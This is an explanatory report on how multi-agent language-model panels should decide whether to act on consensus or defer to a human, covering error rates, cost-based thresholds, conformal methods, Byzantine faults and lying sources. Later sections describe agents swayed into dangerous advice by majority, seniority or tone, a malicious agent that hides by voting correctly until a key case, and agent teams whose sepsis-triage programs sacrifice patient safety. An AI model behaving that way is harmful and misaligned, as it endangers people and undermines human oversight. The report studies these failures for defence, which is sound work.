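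Following the majority is a sensible policy when both options are equally good. If two identical spare routers could take over the traffic, the agents mainly need to choose the same one. A press release on the study, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, warns that groups of agents can agree completely on a wrong decision. This experiment could not show that, because neither option was wrong. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, notes that the agents also had no memory, reward or private information. The experiment does show that agents can reach a consensus without evidence, so consensus alone does not prove that they had any.

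### Agreement that comes late or does not last

Some systems keep a discussion going until the agents agree. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical system that draws eight answers from one model. If the answers differ, it looks up evidence and draws eight more, for up to eight rounds. When Qwen3-8B's first eight answers to a MedQA question all matched, the shared answer was wrong 13.4 per cent of the time. When agreement took until the fourth round, the answer was wrong 58.2 per cent of the time. First-round agreement predicted errors with an AUROC of 67.7, compared with 51.2 for final agreement.

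Some of that loss follows from the design. The system stops as soon as all the answers match, so nearly every finished case has the same score. Its prompt also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", meaning with less uncertainty. Questions that take four rounds are probably harder, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors. Whatever the cause, late agreement is a bad sign for someone deciding whether to act, so the system has to record the round in which agreement formed.

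A majority answer can also change if the discussion continues. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematical problem. After they exchange reasoning, one finds a mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

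Ruan and colleagues therefore let a system act only after enough agents have supported the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds, such as two. This rule would catch the majority for 17. But their proof that answers never get worse assumes that an agent's revised answer is always at least as good as the best answer it has read. They support this assumption with a test in which a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, exchanged solutions. On 90 attempts at competition problems, the weak model changed its answer 70 times and its accuracy rose from 3 to 54 per cent. The strong model changed its answer ten times and became slightly more accurate.

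In the medical study, dissenters who were right usually switched to the wrong majority answer, which contradicts the assumption. A weak model that copies a strong one will improve whether or not it can tell good reasoning from bad. Waiting to see whether agreement lasts can show that the agents have stopped changing their answers, but they will also stop if they have all adopted the same mistake.

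Consensus after discussion was also less repeatable. When Nguyen and colleagues reran MedQA questions on Qwen3-32B with a different random seed, the answer changed in 1.7 per cent of cases where the first votes had been unanimous and 6.7 per cent of cases where consensus came after the report. Part of the difference arises because discussion adds doubtful questions to the unanimous group.

### Planted errors in tasks that call for tools

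The experiments so far used questions with short answers, whereas many agents repair software or search for information. In *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested more recent models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on tasks closer to this work. They arranged three agents in a chain. The first produced a solution containing a planted error, the second reviewed it, and the third read both and wrote the final version. The tasks came from GAIA, which has questions for AI assistants that often require tools; MultiChallenge, which has long conversations; and SWE-bench, which has real software faults. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that survived in six of the twelve arrangements.

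| First agent, reviewer, last agent | GAIA | MultiChallenge | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 94.0 | 100.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT, GPT, GPT | 22.9 | 32.5 | 84.2 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 24.3 | 4.9 | 34.4 |
| Gemini, Claude, Gemini | 91.7 | 99.6 | 73.0 |
| Gemini, Claude, Claude | 23.9 | 8.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Claude | 86.7 | 88.3 | 54.2 |

Shehata and Li conclude that the last agent determines whether an error survives. The fourth and fifth rows support this conclusion, because they differ only in the last agent and their results are far apart. But the last two rows differ only in the reviewer, and their results on GAIA and MultiChallenge are nearly as far apart. The task also mattered, since GPT-5.4 removed most of the planted errors on GAIA but few on SWE-bench.

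The paper also reports how often the last agent kept an error that the reviewer had flagged. It presents these figures as rates among flagged errors, but they are shares of all runs, so they understate how often the last agent ignored a correct warning. With three Gemini agents on GAIA, the reviewer flagged the error in 66.1 per cent of runs. The last agent kept a flagged error in 60.1 per cent of all runs, which means it ignored about nine in ten correct warnings.

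These measurements are fairly crude. A keyword search determined whether the reviewer had caught the error. The error counted as surviving if its marker appeared in the final text, unless a filter recognised the text as a refusal. A last agent that mentioned the marker to reject it could still have been counted as a failure. The paper also claims that adding agents makes errors more stable, but every chain had three agents. Hu varied the number and found that groups of small models settled on wrong answers about as often with 24 agents as with 6.

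So recent models can pass along a planted error even after a correct review, on tasks much closer to practical work than exam questions. Shehata and Li describe no tool calls, so it is still an open question whether the same happens when agents can use tools. An agent that could run the repaired program might have noticed that it still failed.

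## Setting the rule for acting or deferring to a person

To decide whether the system should act on a panel's agreement, the designer needs to know the panel's error rate, how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much time and effort it would take to ask a person instead.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose a wrong action costs *L*, a review by an engineer costs *c*, and the panel is wrong in a share *e* of cases like the present one, such as those in which all three first votes match. If the system acts on all these cases, its errors cost *eL* per case on average. If an engineer reviews them all and always finds the right answer, each case costs *c*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

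*eL* < *c*, or *e* < *c*/*L*

If acting on a wrong answer loses 1,000 and a review costs 20, acting without review is justified only when the error rate is below 2 per cent. Of the two three-agent panels worked out earlier, the one with independent errors is wrong on 0.14 per cent of its unanimous answers. Acting on them loses an average of 1.40 per case, well below the cost of a review. The panel with a shared weakness is wrong on 5.8 per cent, an average loss of 58 per case, so an engineer should review even its unanimous answers. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls this kind of comparison Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper.

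The rate *e* has to describe the kind of case being decided, because the average over all cases can be low even when the rate for one kind is high. Suppose the unanimous panel is wrong on 0.5 per cent of ordinary alarms, but on 10.5 per cent of alarms that follow a change to a neighbouring router. If one alarm in ten follows such a change, the overall error rate is 1.5 per cent, which is under the limit. The system should still defer to a person on those alarms, which a program can recognise from the change log.

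The measured rate is also uncertain. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb: if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Meeting the 2 per cent limit therefore takes about 150 unanimous answers without an error. The break-even formula needs only the expected rate, but using the highest plausible rate is a sensible precaution because any mistake in the estimate will affect every case.

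Some wrong answers can also do more harm than others. Taking a healthy router out of service wastes an engineer's visit, while leaving a failing one in place may cut off customers. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In their main example, a missed warm day is as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm is as bad as three. If the reviewer is perfect, the program should accept a "safe" prediction without review only if its chance of being wrong is at most 1 per cent, but it can accept a "too warm" prediction if that chance is up to 33 per cent. A panel likewise needs a separate limit for each action it might propose.

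The experiment also shows that a more elaborate estimate of risk can lead to more reviews. A model that combined six kinds of warning signal ranked the program's errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 88.9 against 86.9. Yet decisions based on the model required 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on confidence. To apply the 1 per cent limit, the model had to estimate very small probabilities accurately, and it had learned from only 1,195 days.

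It is safer to ask the agents only how likely an answer is, and to handle the costs of errors in ordinary code, than to tell the agents the costs and let them adjust. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four language-model code reviewers with two prompts, one giving a high cost of error and the other equal costs. A program applied the same threshold to the probabilities from both prompts. For all four reviewers, the high-cost prompt led to larger losses. Keeping the costs in code doesn't guarantee a useful rule, though. With the equal-cost probabilities, the program accepted at most 2.25 per cent of the candidates at the high-cost threshold.

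### When the reviewer can be wrong

The 2 per cent limit assumes that review always finds the right answer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption. If errors remain in a share *r* of reviewed cases, a review costs *c* + *rL* in all, and acting is cheaper when

*e* < *r* + *c*/*L*

If the engineer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 3 per cent. If the engineer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the limit is 7 per cent, and the panel with the shared weakness passes at 5.8 per cent. It passes because the engineer is too little better than the panel to justify the cost of a review, not because the panel has improved.

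The rule has to use the engineer's error rate on the deferred cases, which may be much harder than average. Yu and colleagues prove that deferring a group of cases makes a system more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that group. An engineer who diagnoses 98 per cent of all alarms correctly may do far worse on those on which the panel disagrees.

The panel's answer can also mislead the reviewer. Tan cites research showing that experts, like beginners, tend to accept wrong advice from automated systems, and that training alone does not prevent it. *Unanimously Wrong*, the medical study by Wang and colleagues, cites a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, although the physicians had taken a course on AI. An engineer who first reads that three agents agree on a failing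 part may look less hard for another cause. One precaution is to show the engineer the measurements and the log of changes, and to reveal the panel's votes only after the engineer has recorded a diagnosis.

The cost of review includes any losses during the wait. If a router loses traffic worth 30 before an engineer reaches it, each review costs 50 in total and the limit rises to 5 per cent.

When there are more deferred cases than engineers can review, they should start with the cases where a review saves the most, which are not always the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose each review costs 20. One proposed action has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which would cost 500, and another has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, which would cost 5,000. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing the first saves 50 − 20 = 30 on average, and reviewing the second saves 150 − 20 = 130. *Risk Is Not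 Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error.

### Actions that cannot be undone

If the system can put a healthy router back into service within minutes, wrongly removing it causes only a few minutes' loss. The loss from an irreversible action is not limited in this way. Suppose that wrongly erasing a router's only settings would cost 100,000. With a review cost of 20, the limit on the error rate falls to 0.02 per cent, and even the panel with independent errors exceeds it. Showing that a panel meets this limit would take about 15,000 unanimous answers without an error, and hardly any operator will have that many labelled cases of a rare action.

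The reviewer's errors also matter more. An engineer who is wrong 1 per cent of the time leaves an expected loss of 1,000 per case. A second engineer who caught half of those errors would reduce that loss by 500 per case, before subtracting the cost of the second review.

The break-even rule compares average costs, so it suits a system that makes thousands of small decisions better than a company that a single wrong action could ruin, since that company may not last long enough for the average to matter. If nobody can put a credible figure on the loss, the formula gives no limit, and a person should decide whether to approve the action, however strongly the agents agree. Often the system can take a reversible step first. For example, it can take the router out of service but not erase its settings until an engineer has examined it.

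### From stated probabilities to a list of answers

Three matching votes look the same whether the agents were nearly certain or nearly undecided. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents Conformal Social Choice, a method developed at Amazon's cloud business and the bank HSBC that uses the information about confidence that a vote discards. It works on questions with a fixed list of possible answers.

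1. Each agent gives a probability for every answer, and a program averages the agents' probabilities.
2. The designer runs the panel on a set of labelled cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the average probability of the true answer, so a high score means that the panel thought the truth unlikely.
3. The designer chooses a miss rate *α*, such as 5 per cent. With *n* labelled cases, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. This score is the threshold *q*.
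4. In a new case, the program keeps every answer whose average probability is at least 1 − *q*.
5. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remains, a person reviews the whole case.

Suppose an operator has 99 labelled router faults and chooses a 5 per cent miss rate. The position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.88, the program keeps every cause with an average probability of at least 0.12. Now a new alarm arrives:

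| Possible cause | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing part | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | yes |
| Neighbour's changed settings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.23 | yes |
| Overload | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | no |

A vote would be unanimous, because all three agents rank a failing part as the most likely cause. But two causes remain on the list, so the case goes to an engineer. If the averages had been 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, only the failing part would have remained, and the system would have acted.

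The 99 labelled cases and the new case give 100 scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. The list leaves out the true cause only if the new score is above the 95th lowest of the other 99, which puts it among the five highest. The miss rate is therefore at most 5 in 100. The share of cases whose list contains the true cause is also called coverage, but it differs from the share of cases that a system decides itself.

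This argument holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, which only makes the lists longer. But a designer who wants to put a combined probability straight into the break-even rule needs that probability to be accurate. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) corrects an agent's estimates before applying Chow's rule, because the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate.

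Whether the system should act also depends on how it combines the agents' probabilities. Suppose two agents each put the chance of a failing part at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the system should multiply the odds if the agents have independent evidence and the chance of a failing part was 50 per cent beforehand. That gives 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent, which is enough to act under the 2 per cent limit. If both agents have only read the same log, the combined figure should stay at 90 per cent, and the system should defer. Agents on a panel usually read the same evidence, so averaging their probabilities is safer.

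### How well the lists catch wrong consensus

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, which discussed multiple-choice questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. They calibrated the method on half of the questions and tested it on the other 4,158. By the fourth and last round, the agents had reached a wrong consensus on 586 questions and a correct one on 3,434.

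With a 5 per cent miss rate, the system would have deferred 81.9 per cent of the wrong-consensus cases to a person, because more than one answer remained on the list. The team compared this with three simpler rules. The first acts if the highest average probability is at least 0.95, the second tunes that threshold on the labelled questions, and the third tunes a threshold on entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns and the numbers of questions.

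| Rule | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged | Error among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every consensus | 0% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Conformal list | 81.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% |
| Probability of at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 4.6% |
| Tuned probability | 79.7% | 33.5% | 5.0% |
| Tuned entropy | 80.0% | 35.1% | 5.0% |

All four rules are much better than acting whenever the agents agree, but none meets the 2 per cent limit. The fixed-threshold rule did almost as well as the conformal list and sent fewer right answers to a person, so most of the benefit evidently comes from using probabilities at all. Unlike the threshold, the conformal method gives the reviewer a list of answers that are still plausible. Whether that helps depends on the reviewer, who may be too quick to dismiss an answer that is not on the list.

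Results varied widely between subjects. In law, the method flagged 97.5 per cent of wrong consensus but also 95.9 per cent of right consensus, which left the system almost nothing to act on without a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong answers. The panel's top answer was right on about 94 per cent of the mathematics questions, so listing that answer alone nearly met the 95 per cent target and a second was rarely needed.

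### Limits of the guarantee

The break-even rule needs the error rate among the cases on which the system acts, but the guarantee limits only how often the list omits the true answer across all cases. With a 5 per cent miss rate, up to 5 lists in 100 can lack the true answer on average, and all five may be lists with a single answer. If the system acts on half of its cases, as many as one action in ten could then be wrong. The law questions are close to an example of this. The lists contained the right answer for 96.4 per cent of the questions, but only 18 unanimous answers were the only answers on their lists, and 4 of those were wrong.

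To guarantee the 2 per cent limit for a system that acts on half of its cases, the designer would need to lower the miss rate to 1 per cent. At that setting, the final lists averaged 9.2 of the ten options in law and 8.3 in physics. The threshold at so low a rate depends on the labelled cases that the panel got most badly wrong, where the true answer had a probability near zero, so the program has to keep nearly every answer. Discussion made this worse, because the agents became more confident in their remaining mistakes. The physics lists had averaged 7.5 options before discussion. This is another reason to base the rule on what the agents said before discussion.

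The guarantee also does not cover a system that stops as soon as one answer remains. The team calibrated a separate threshold for each round, and the miss rate holds for any round the designer chooses in advance. If the system checks the list after every round, a wrong answer has several chances to be the only one left. In the tests, answers that stood alone before the final round were right 90.0 to 96.8 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, but these figures describe only the questions tested.

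The guarantee also no longer holds if the cases change. An operator who installs a new type of router, or whose model supplier releases an update, can no longer assume that a new case resembles the 99 labelled ones. Yu and colleagues added a check that flags inputs unlike the training data and treats the prediction as having at least a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. When they ran their program at ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but that result assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and are unlimited in number. This kind of check also misses changes that leave the inputs looking familiar, such as a software update after which the same readings have a different cause.

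Finally, someone has to list the possible answers. If that list omits the true cause of a router's failure, no threshold can include that cause among the answers kept.

### Searching for evidence against the answer

A probability threshold is least useful when every agent is confidently wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026) focuses on these cases. Its medical system draws eight answers at a time from one small model, so its "panel" is copies of the same model. The table shows how often the first eight answers of Qwen3-8B all matched, and how often the shared answer was wrong.

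| Medical test | Unanimous | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

A model with extra training in medical reasoning, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, did better on MedQA, but 6.2 per cent of its unanimous answers were still wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model keeps a unanimous answer when it sees contrary evidence. After a unanimous vote, the model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its own answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents from a medical library. The model then answers eight more times with the documents in view. It is told to act on a devil's advocate's challenge but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The consensus counts as changed if most of the new answers do not support it.

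In the first three tests in the table, wrong consensus changed in 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of cases and right consensus in 3.3 to 5.5 per cent. To find out why, the team varied the instruction and the documents for the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, 100 of which were wrong.

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong consensus changed | Right consensus changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | evidence against the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
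| Devil's advocate | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Devil's advocate | from other questions | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | evidence against the answer | 12.0% | 3.6% |

Telling the model to doubt itself had no effect, while the documents had nearly the same effect under a neutral instruction. This is good evidence that the model responded to what the documents contained. It also fits Hu's argument that a system cannot very reliably identify which of its answers are right using information it already has.

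But the search catches only a few of the errors. Of the 100 wrong answers, 14 changed, along with about 27 of the 646 right ones. If the system deferred all 41 to a person and acted on the rest, its error rate would fall only from 13.4 to 12.2 per cent. The number of the eight new answers that stayed the same is a more sensitive signal than whether the majority changed. Wang and colleagues combined this number with a measure of how well the eight original explanations supported each other. The combination separated wrong from right unanimous answers with an AUROC of 68.5, whereas the votes could not separate them because they were identical.

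They then set a threshold by a method that suits the break-even rule better than a conformal list does. For each candidate threshold, a program counts the errors among the labelled cases that the system would have answered. It calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were above a chosen target. The system uses the most permissive threshold for which this probability is low enough, under a standard made stricter to allow for the number of thresholds tried. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the error rate among answered cases will be below the target with 95 per cent confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar method that works with any measure of uncertainty.

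With a target error rate of 15 per cent, the medical system answered 55 per cent of the unanimous MedQA questions and was wrong on 9.0 per cent of those it answered. With more labelled questions, it met a target of 10 per cent, but answered only 22 per cent of the unanimous questions and was wrong on 6.5 per cent of those. If a wrong action costs 1,000, a 6.5 per cent error rate is acceptable only when a review costs more than 65. When the labelled questions from two medical tests were combined, no threshold met any target, because the panel's error rates on the two tests were too different. These models are small, and stronger ones should start from a lower error rate, but each kind of case will still need its own labelled examples.

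The search is fairly slow, taking a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the original answers. Some models also drop correct answers too easily when shown counter-evidence. Llama-3.1-8B dropped up to 28.3 per cent of its correct consensus answers.

### Bounds for each case and rules for stopping

A single threshold treats all cases above it alike. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), by the developers of Conformal Social Choice, proposes an act-or-defer bound that is estimated separately for each case. A program describes the state of a discussion by two numbers: the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next one. It then finds the labelled discussions with the most similar numbers and calculates how often their leading answers were right. It subtracts one margin from this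 share for imperfect similarity and another for the limited number of examples. If the result is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise the agents discuss for another round. If the result is still too low after the fourth round, the case goes to a person.

Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one covers a system that may stop after any round. But it assumes that the margin for similarity is large enough and that the two numbers leave out little that matters. The designer can't prove either assumption. The guarantee also limits wrong actions as a share of all cases, whereas the break-even rule needs the error rate among the cases where the system acts. On MMLU-Pro, the system acted on 71.1 per cent of questions and acted wrongly on 4.4 per cent of all questions, so about 6.1 per cent of its actions were wrong.

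The paper emphasises that the method used only 9 to 12 per cent of its permitted wrong actions on four of the six tests. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the allowance exceeded the panel's overall error rate on all six tests. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the allowance was 38 per cent of all questions, while acting on every final answer would have been wrong on only about 16 per cent. When the team tuned simple probability thresholds to act on the same share of cases, accuracy was within 1.6 points of the new method's.

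The margin for limited examples would also be a serious practical obstacle. With the published settings, it is about 7.7 percentage points even when the program uses 512 similar discussions, the largest number it considers. Even if the panel had been right in all 512, the method could not have shown that its error rate was below 7 per cent. Reducing this margin alone to 2 points would take about 7,500 similar discussions. A plain count needs only about 150 cases without an error to support a 2 per cent limit on the error rate, but that limit applies to one fixed rule and not to each case separately.

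Sequential stopping rules are meant only to end a discussion once it is no longer useful. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised for inspecting goods one at a time. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. A program divides the likelihood of that score if the agents have settled on a right answer by its likelihood if they have not, then multiplies the ratios from successive rounds. The discussion stops when the product reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, or after eight rounds.

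Morandi used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents, which are stronger than the models in most of these studies. On school mathematics, the rule nearly always stopped after one round. It used about 4 model calls per question and got 97.0 per cent right, while five rounds of discussion used 15 calls and got 99.0 per cent right. But a single vote among the three agents also got 99.0 per cent right with 3 calls, so skipping the discussion saved the most calls without reducing accuracy.

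On the knowledge test MMLU, the stopping rule ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5 per cent of questions. The reason was already visible in forty labelled questions, where the judge's agreement score averaged 0.93 when the panel's final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. The second average is a rough estimate, because forty questions can have included only a handful of wrong answers. Still, a designer can make this comparison with little effort before building any stopping rule. If agreement scores as high when the panel is wrong as when it is right, more rounds of discussion will not reveal which cases to defer to a person.

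## Preparing for faulty, dishonest or passive agents

A panel's measured error rate holds only while its agents behave as they did on the labelled cases. In operation, an agent may crash and send nothing, repeat a false claim that an attacker planted in a document, or leave a check to the other agents.

### Byzantine faults

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty member of a group may do anything, including telling different members different things. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. In 1980 the same three had proved that if members cannot sign their messages, a group can guarantee agreement only if it has more than three times as many members as faulty ones. Such a group needs at least four members to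 tolerate one faulty member and at least seven to tolerate two.

In a group of three agents, one faulty agent can prevent the other two from agreeing. Suppose a coordinator tells agents A and B whether to restart a router, and one of the three is faulty. A receives "restart" from the coordinator, but B reports having received "wait". Either B is lying or the coordinator told them different things, and A can't tell which because it receives the same two messages in both cases. A has to obey the coordinator, because B may be the liar. But an honest B would obey the coordinator for the same reason, so a faulty coordinator can make A restart the router while B waits.

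Adding a third recipient, C, solves the problem. Each recipient passes the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of its three reports. If a faulty coordinator tells A and B to restart and C to wait, all three recipients end up with the same reports and restart. If C is faulty, A and B each still have two true reports, which form a majority. Signed orders make the extra recipient unnecessary, because B can't alter a signed order unnoticed, and recipients can detect a coordinator that signs two different orders by comparing them.

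These protocols ensure agreement on a value, whether or not the value is true. In this theory, an honest agent is one that follows the protocol. If every honest agent misreads the router's measurements in the same way, they will agree on the mistake, and the protocol will have worked as designed.

Most panels don't need such a protocol, because every agent sends its vote to one program that counts it once. A faulty agent's vote can still lead the panel to a wrong answer. Suppose an agent that always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of the three agents with independent errors, each wrong in 10 per cent of cases. The majority is now wrong whenever either honest agent is wrong, which happens in 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of cases instead of 2.8 per cent. Under a consensus rule, the panel never agrees on a right answer, and it agrees on a wrong one in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases instead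 of 0.1 per cent.

An operator would soon notice that the agents had almost stopped reaching consensus. But an attacker who controls one agent could have it vote correctly on ordinary cases and wrongly on the one that matters, and the panel's record would look normal until then.

### Groups that never settle

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, turned the Byzantine problem into a game for language models. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a proposed number and a reason, reads their proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number, which can be any number that at least one of them started with.

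In 600 games with no faulty agents, groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents succeeded in only 41.6 per cent. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of 4 to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. A warning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although none were.

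The team then added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones. Even one made success much rarer, although faulty agents had to send everyone the same message, which the theory does not require. The groups hardly ever settled on a bad number and mostly failed by running out of rounds.

Results from models this small are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would behave. In an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of 50 stronger models always reached consensus, though they had only two options to choose from. The game also does not require agents, since ordinary code could pick the lowest proposal in a single step.

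Failing to settle is fairly safe if unsettled cases go to a person. It is less safe if the router is losing traffic in the meantime, or if an attacker can use one stubborn agent to send the engineers more cases than they can review. The system therefore needs a time limit, and it should count an agent that has not answered as absent, never as agreeing.

### When weaker models play the malicious agents

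Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) were much more optimistic in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*. They connected seven agents, made up to six of them "malicious", and found that language-model agents were sceptical of wrong messages. With six malicious agents and every agent able to read the others' messages, the group still answered nine of ten school mathematics problems correctly. Zheng and colleagues say that such groups can often tolerate more faulty agents than the classical one-third limit allows.

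However, the malicious agents were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. Before any exchange, 62.9 per cent of the seven agents' answers in that group were right, so even if the strong agent made no mistakes, the six malicious ones must have been right 57 per cent of the time. An agent can also check an answer to a mathematics problem by reworking it, whereas the number game has no correct answer. The one-third limit concerns a guarantee that holds whatever a faulty member does, and ten questions with a weak model cannot test that guarantee.

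In another test, on ten questions about safety, the result depended heavily on which agents could read each other's messages. With six malicious agents, the group answered eight questions correctly when all the agents were connected to each other, but only one when every message had to pass through a malicious agent in the middle.

Zheng and colleagues then proposed weighting answers by confidence. Their rule picks the answer whose supporters are most confident on average, and uses the number of supporters only to break a tie. When a trained classifier read each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity, the group got every question right. When the agents stated their own confidence, the fully connected group got three of the ten safety questions right. Relying on stated confidence also lets a single dishonest agent win by claiming complete certainty.

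### A source that lies

Even if every agent on a panel is honest, some of what they read may be false. Anthropic tested how well its models cope with a lying source. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not observe. Four scripted sources each reported part of the situation, and one lied at a fixed rate. The listener got no warning, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

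As the source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic compared them with a simple strategy that treats a source as the liar, and ignores it, once it has contradicted two others. Ordinary code could apply a similar rule to agents that report facts in a fixed form. But if two copies of one model make the same mistake, the rule would exclude the honest agent that contradicts them.

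Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would protect them from liars but worsen hidden-profile failures, because the group would be less likely to believe an agent that alone holds a decisive fact. It is better for an agent to cite the log entry behind its claim, so that someone can check the claim without deciding how far to trust the agent.

### Numbers, titles and tone

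Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, tested whether a discussion can make a model accept advice it would otherwise reject. They wrote 100 cases in which web documents mix safe and dangerous advice. Agents discussed each case, with some told to argue for the dangerous advice. An arbiter model then read the documents and the discussion and decided. The team varied who argued for what, and how, but kept the documents the same. The table shows how often the arbiter, deepseek-chat, adopted the dangerous advice.

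| Discussion | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% |
| One agent argues for the dangerous advice | 1% | 0% |
| A majority argues for it | 68% | 100% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for it | 14% | 86% |
| Its advocates sound certain, the others cautious | 33% | 100% |
| Both sides sound only as sure as their evidence allows | 0% | 6% |

GPT-4o and two Qwen models were similarly easy to sway. The majority result may reflect the number of advocates or the number of arguments, because more advocates also make more arguments for their side. A title such as "Senior Systems Architect" made a lone advocate persuasive in most cases, which is harder to justify because the title adds no evidence.

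In Mao and colleagues' remedy, the arbiter writes down an answer from the documents before it sees the discussion. It then reads a version of the discussion without names, titles or claims of certainty, and may change its answer only because of evidence it had overlooked. This reduced the worst rate to 2 per cent or less for all four models. Most of the improvement came from the early answer. In a separate comparison, the worst rate was 5 per cent with the full method, 16 per cent without the early answer, and 4 per cent with names and titles left in. Simply telling the arbiter to resist peer pressure worked badly, because the program could not read 81 per cent of its outputs under majority pressure.

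The remedy only undoes harm that the discussion caused. A single model that read only the documents did not adopt the dangerous advice in any of the 100 cases. This is another reason for a panel whose agents all have the same evidence to vote before any discussion and to keep those votes.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

An agent can also contribute to harm by doing its own part of a job properly and ignoring the rest. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models to look for the cause.

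In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could meet both. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents based on the same model.

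When Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, worked in teams, its programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A designer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the strength of its model or from its results on another task.

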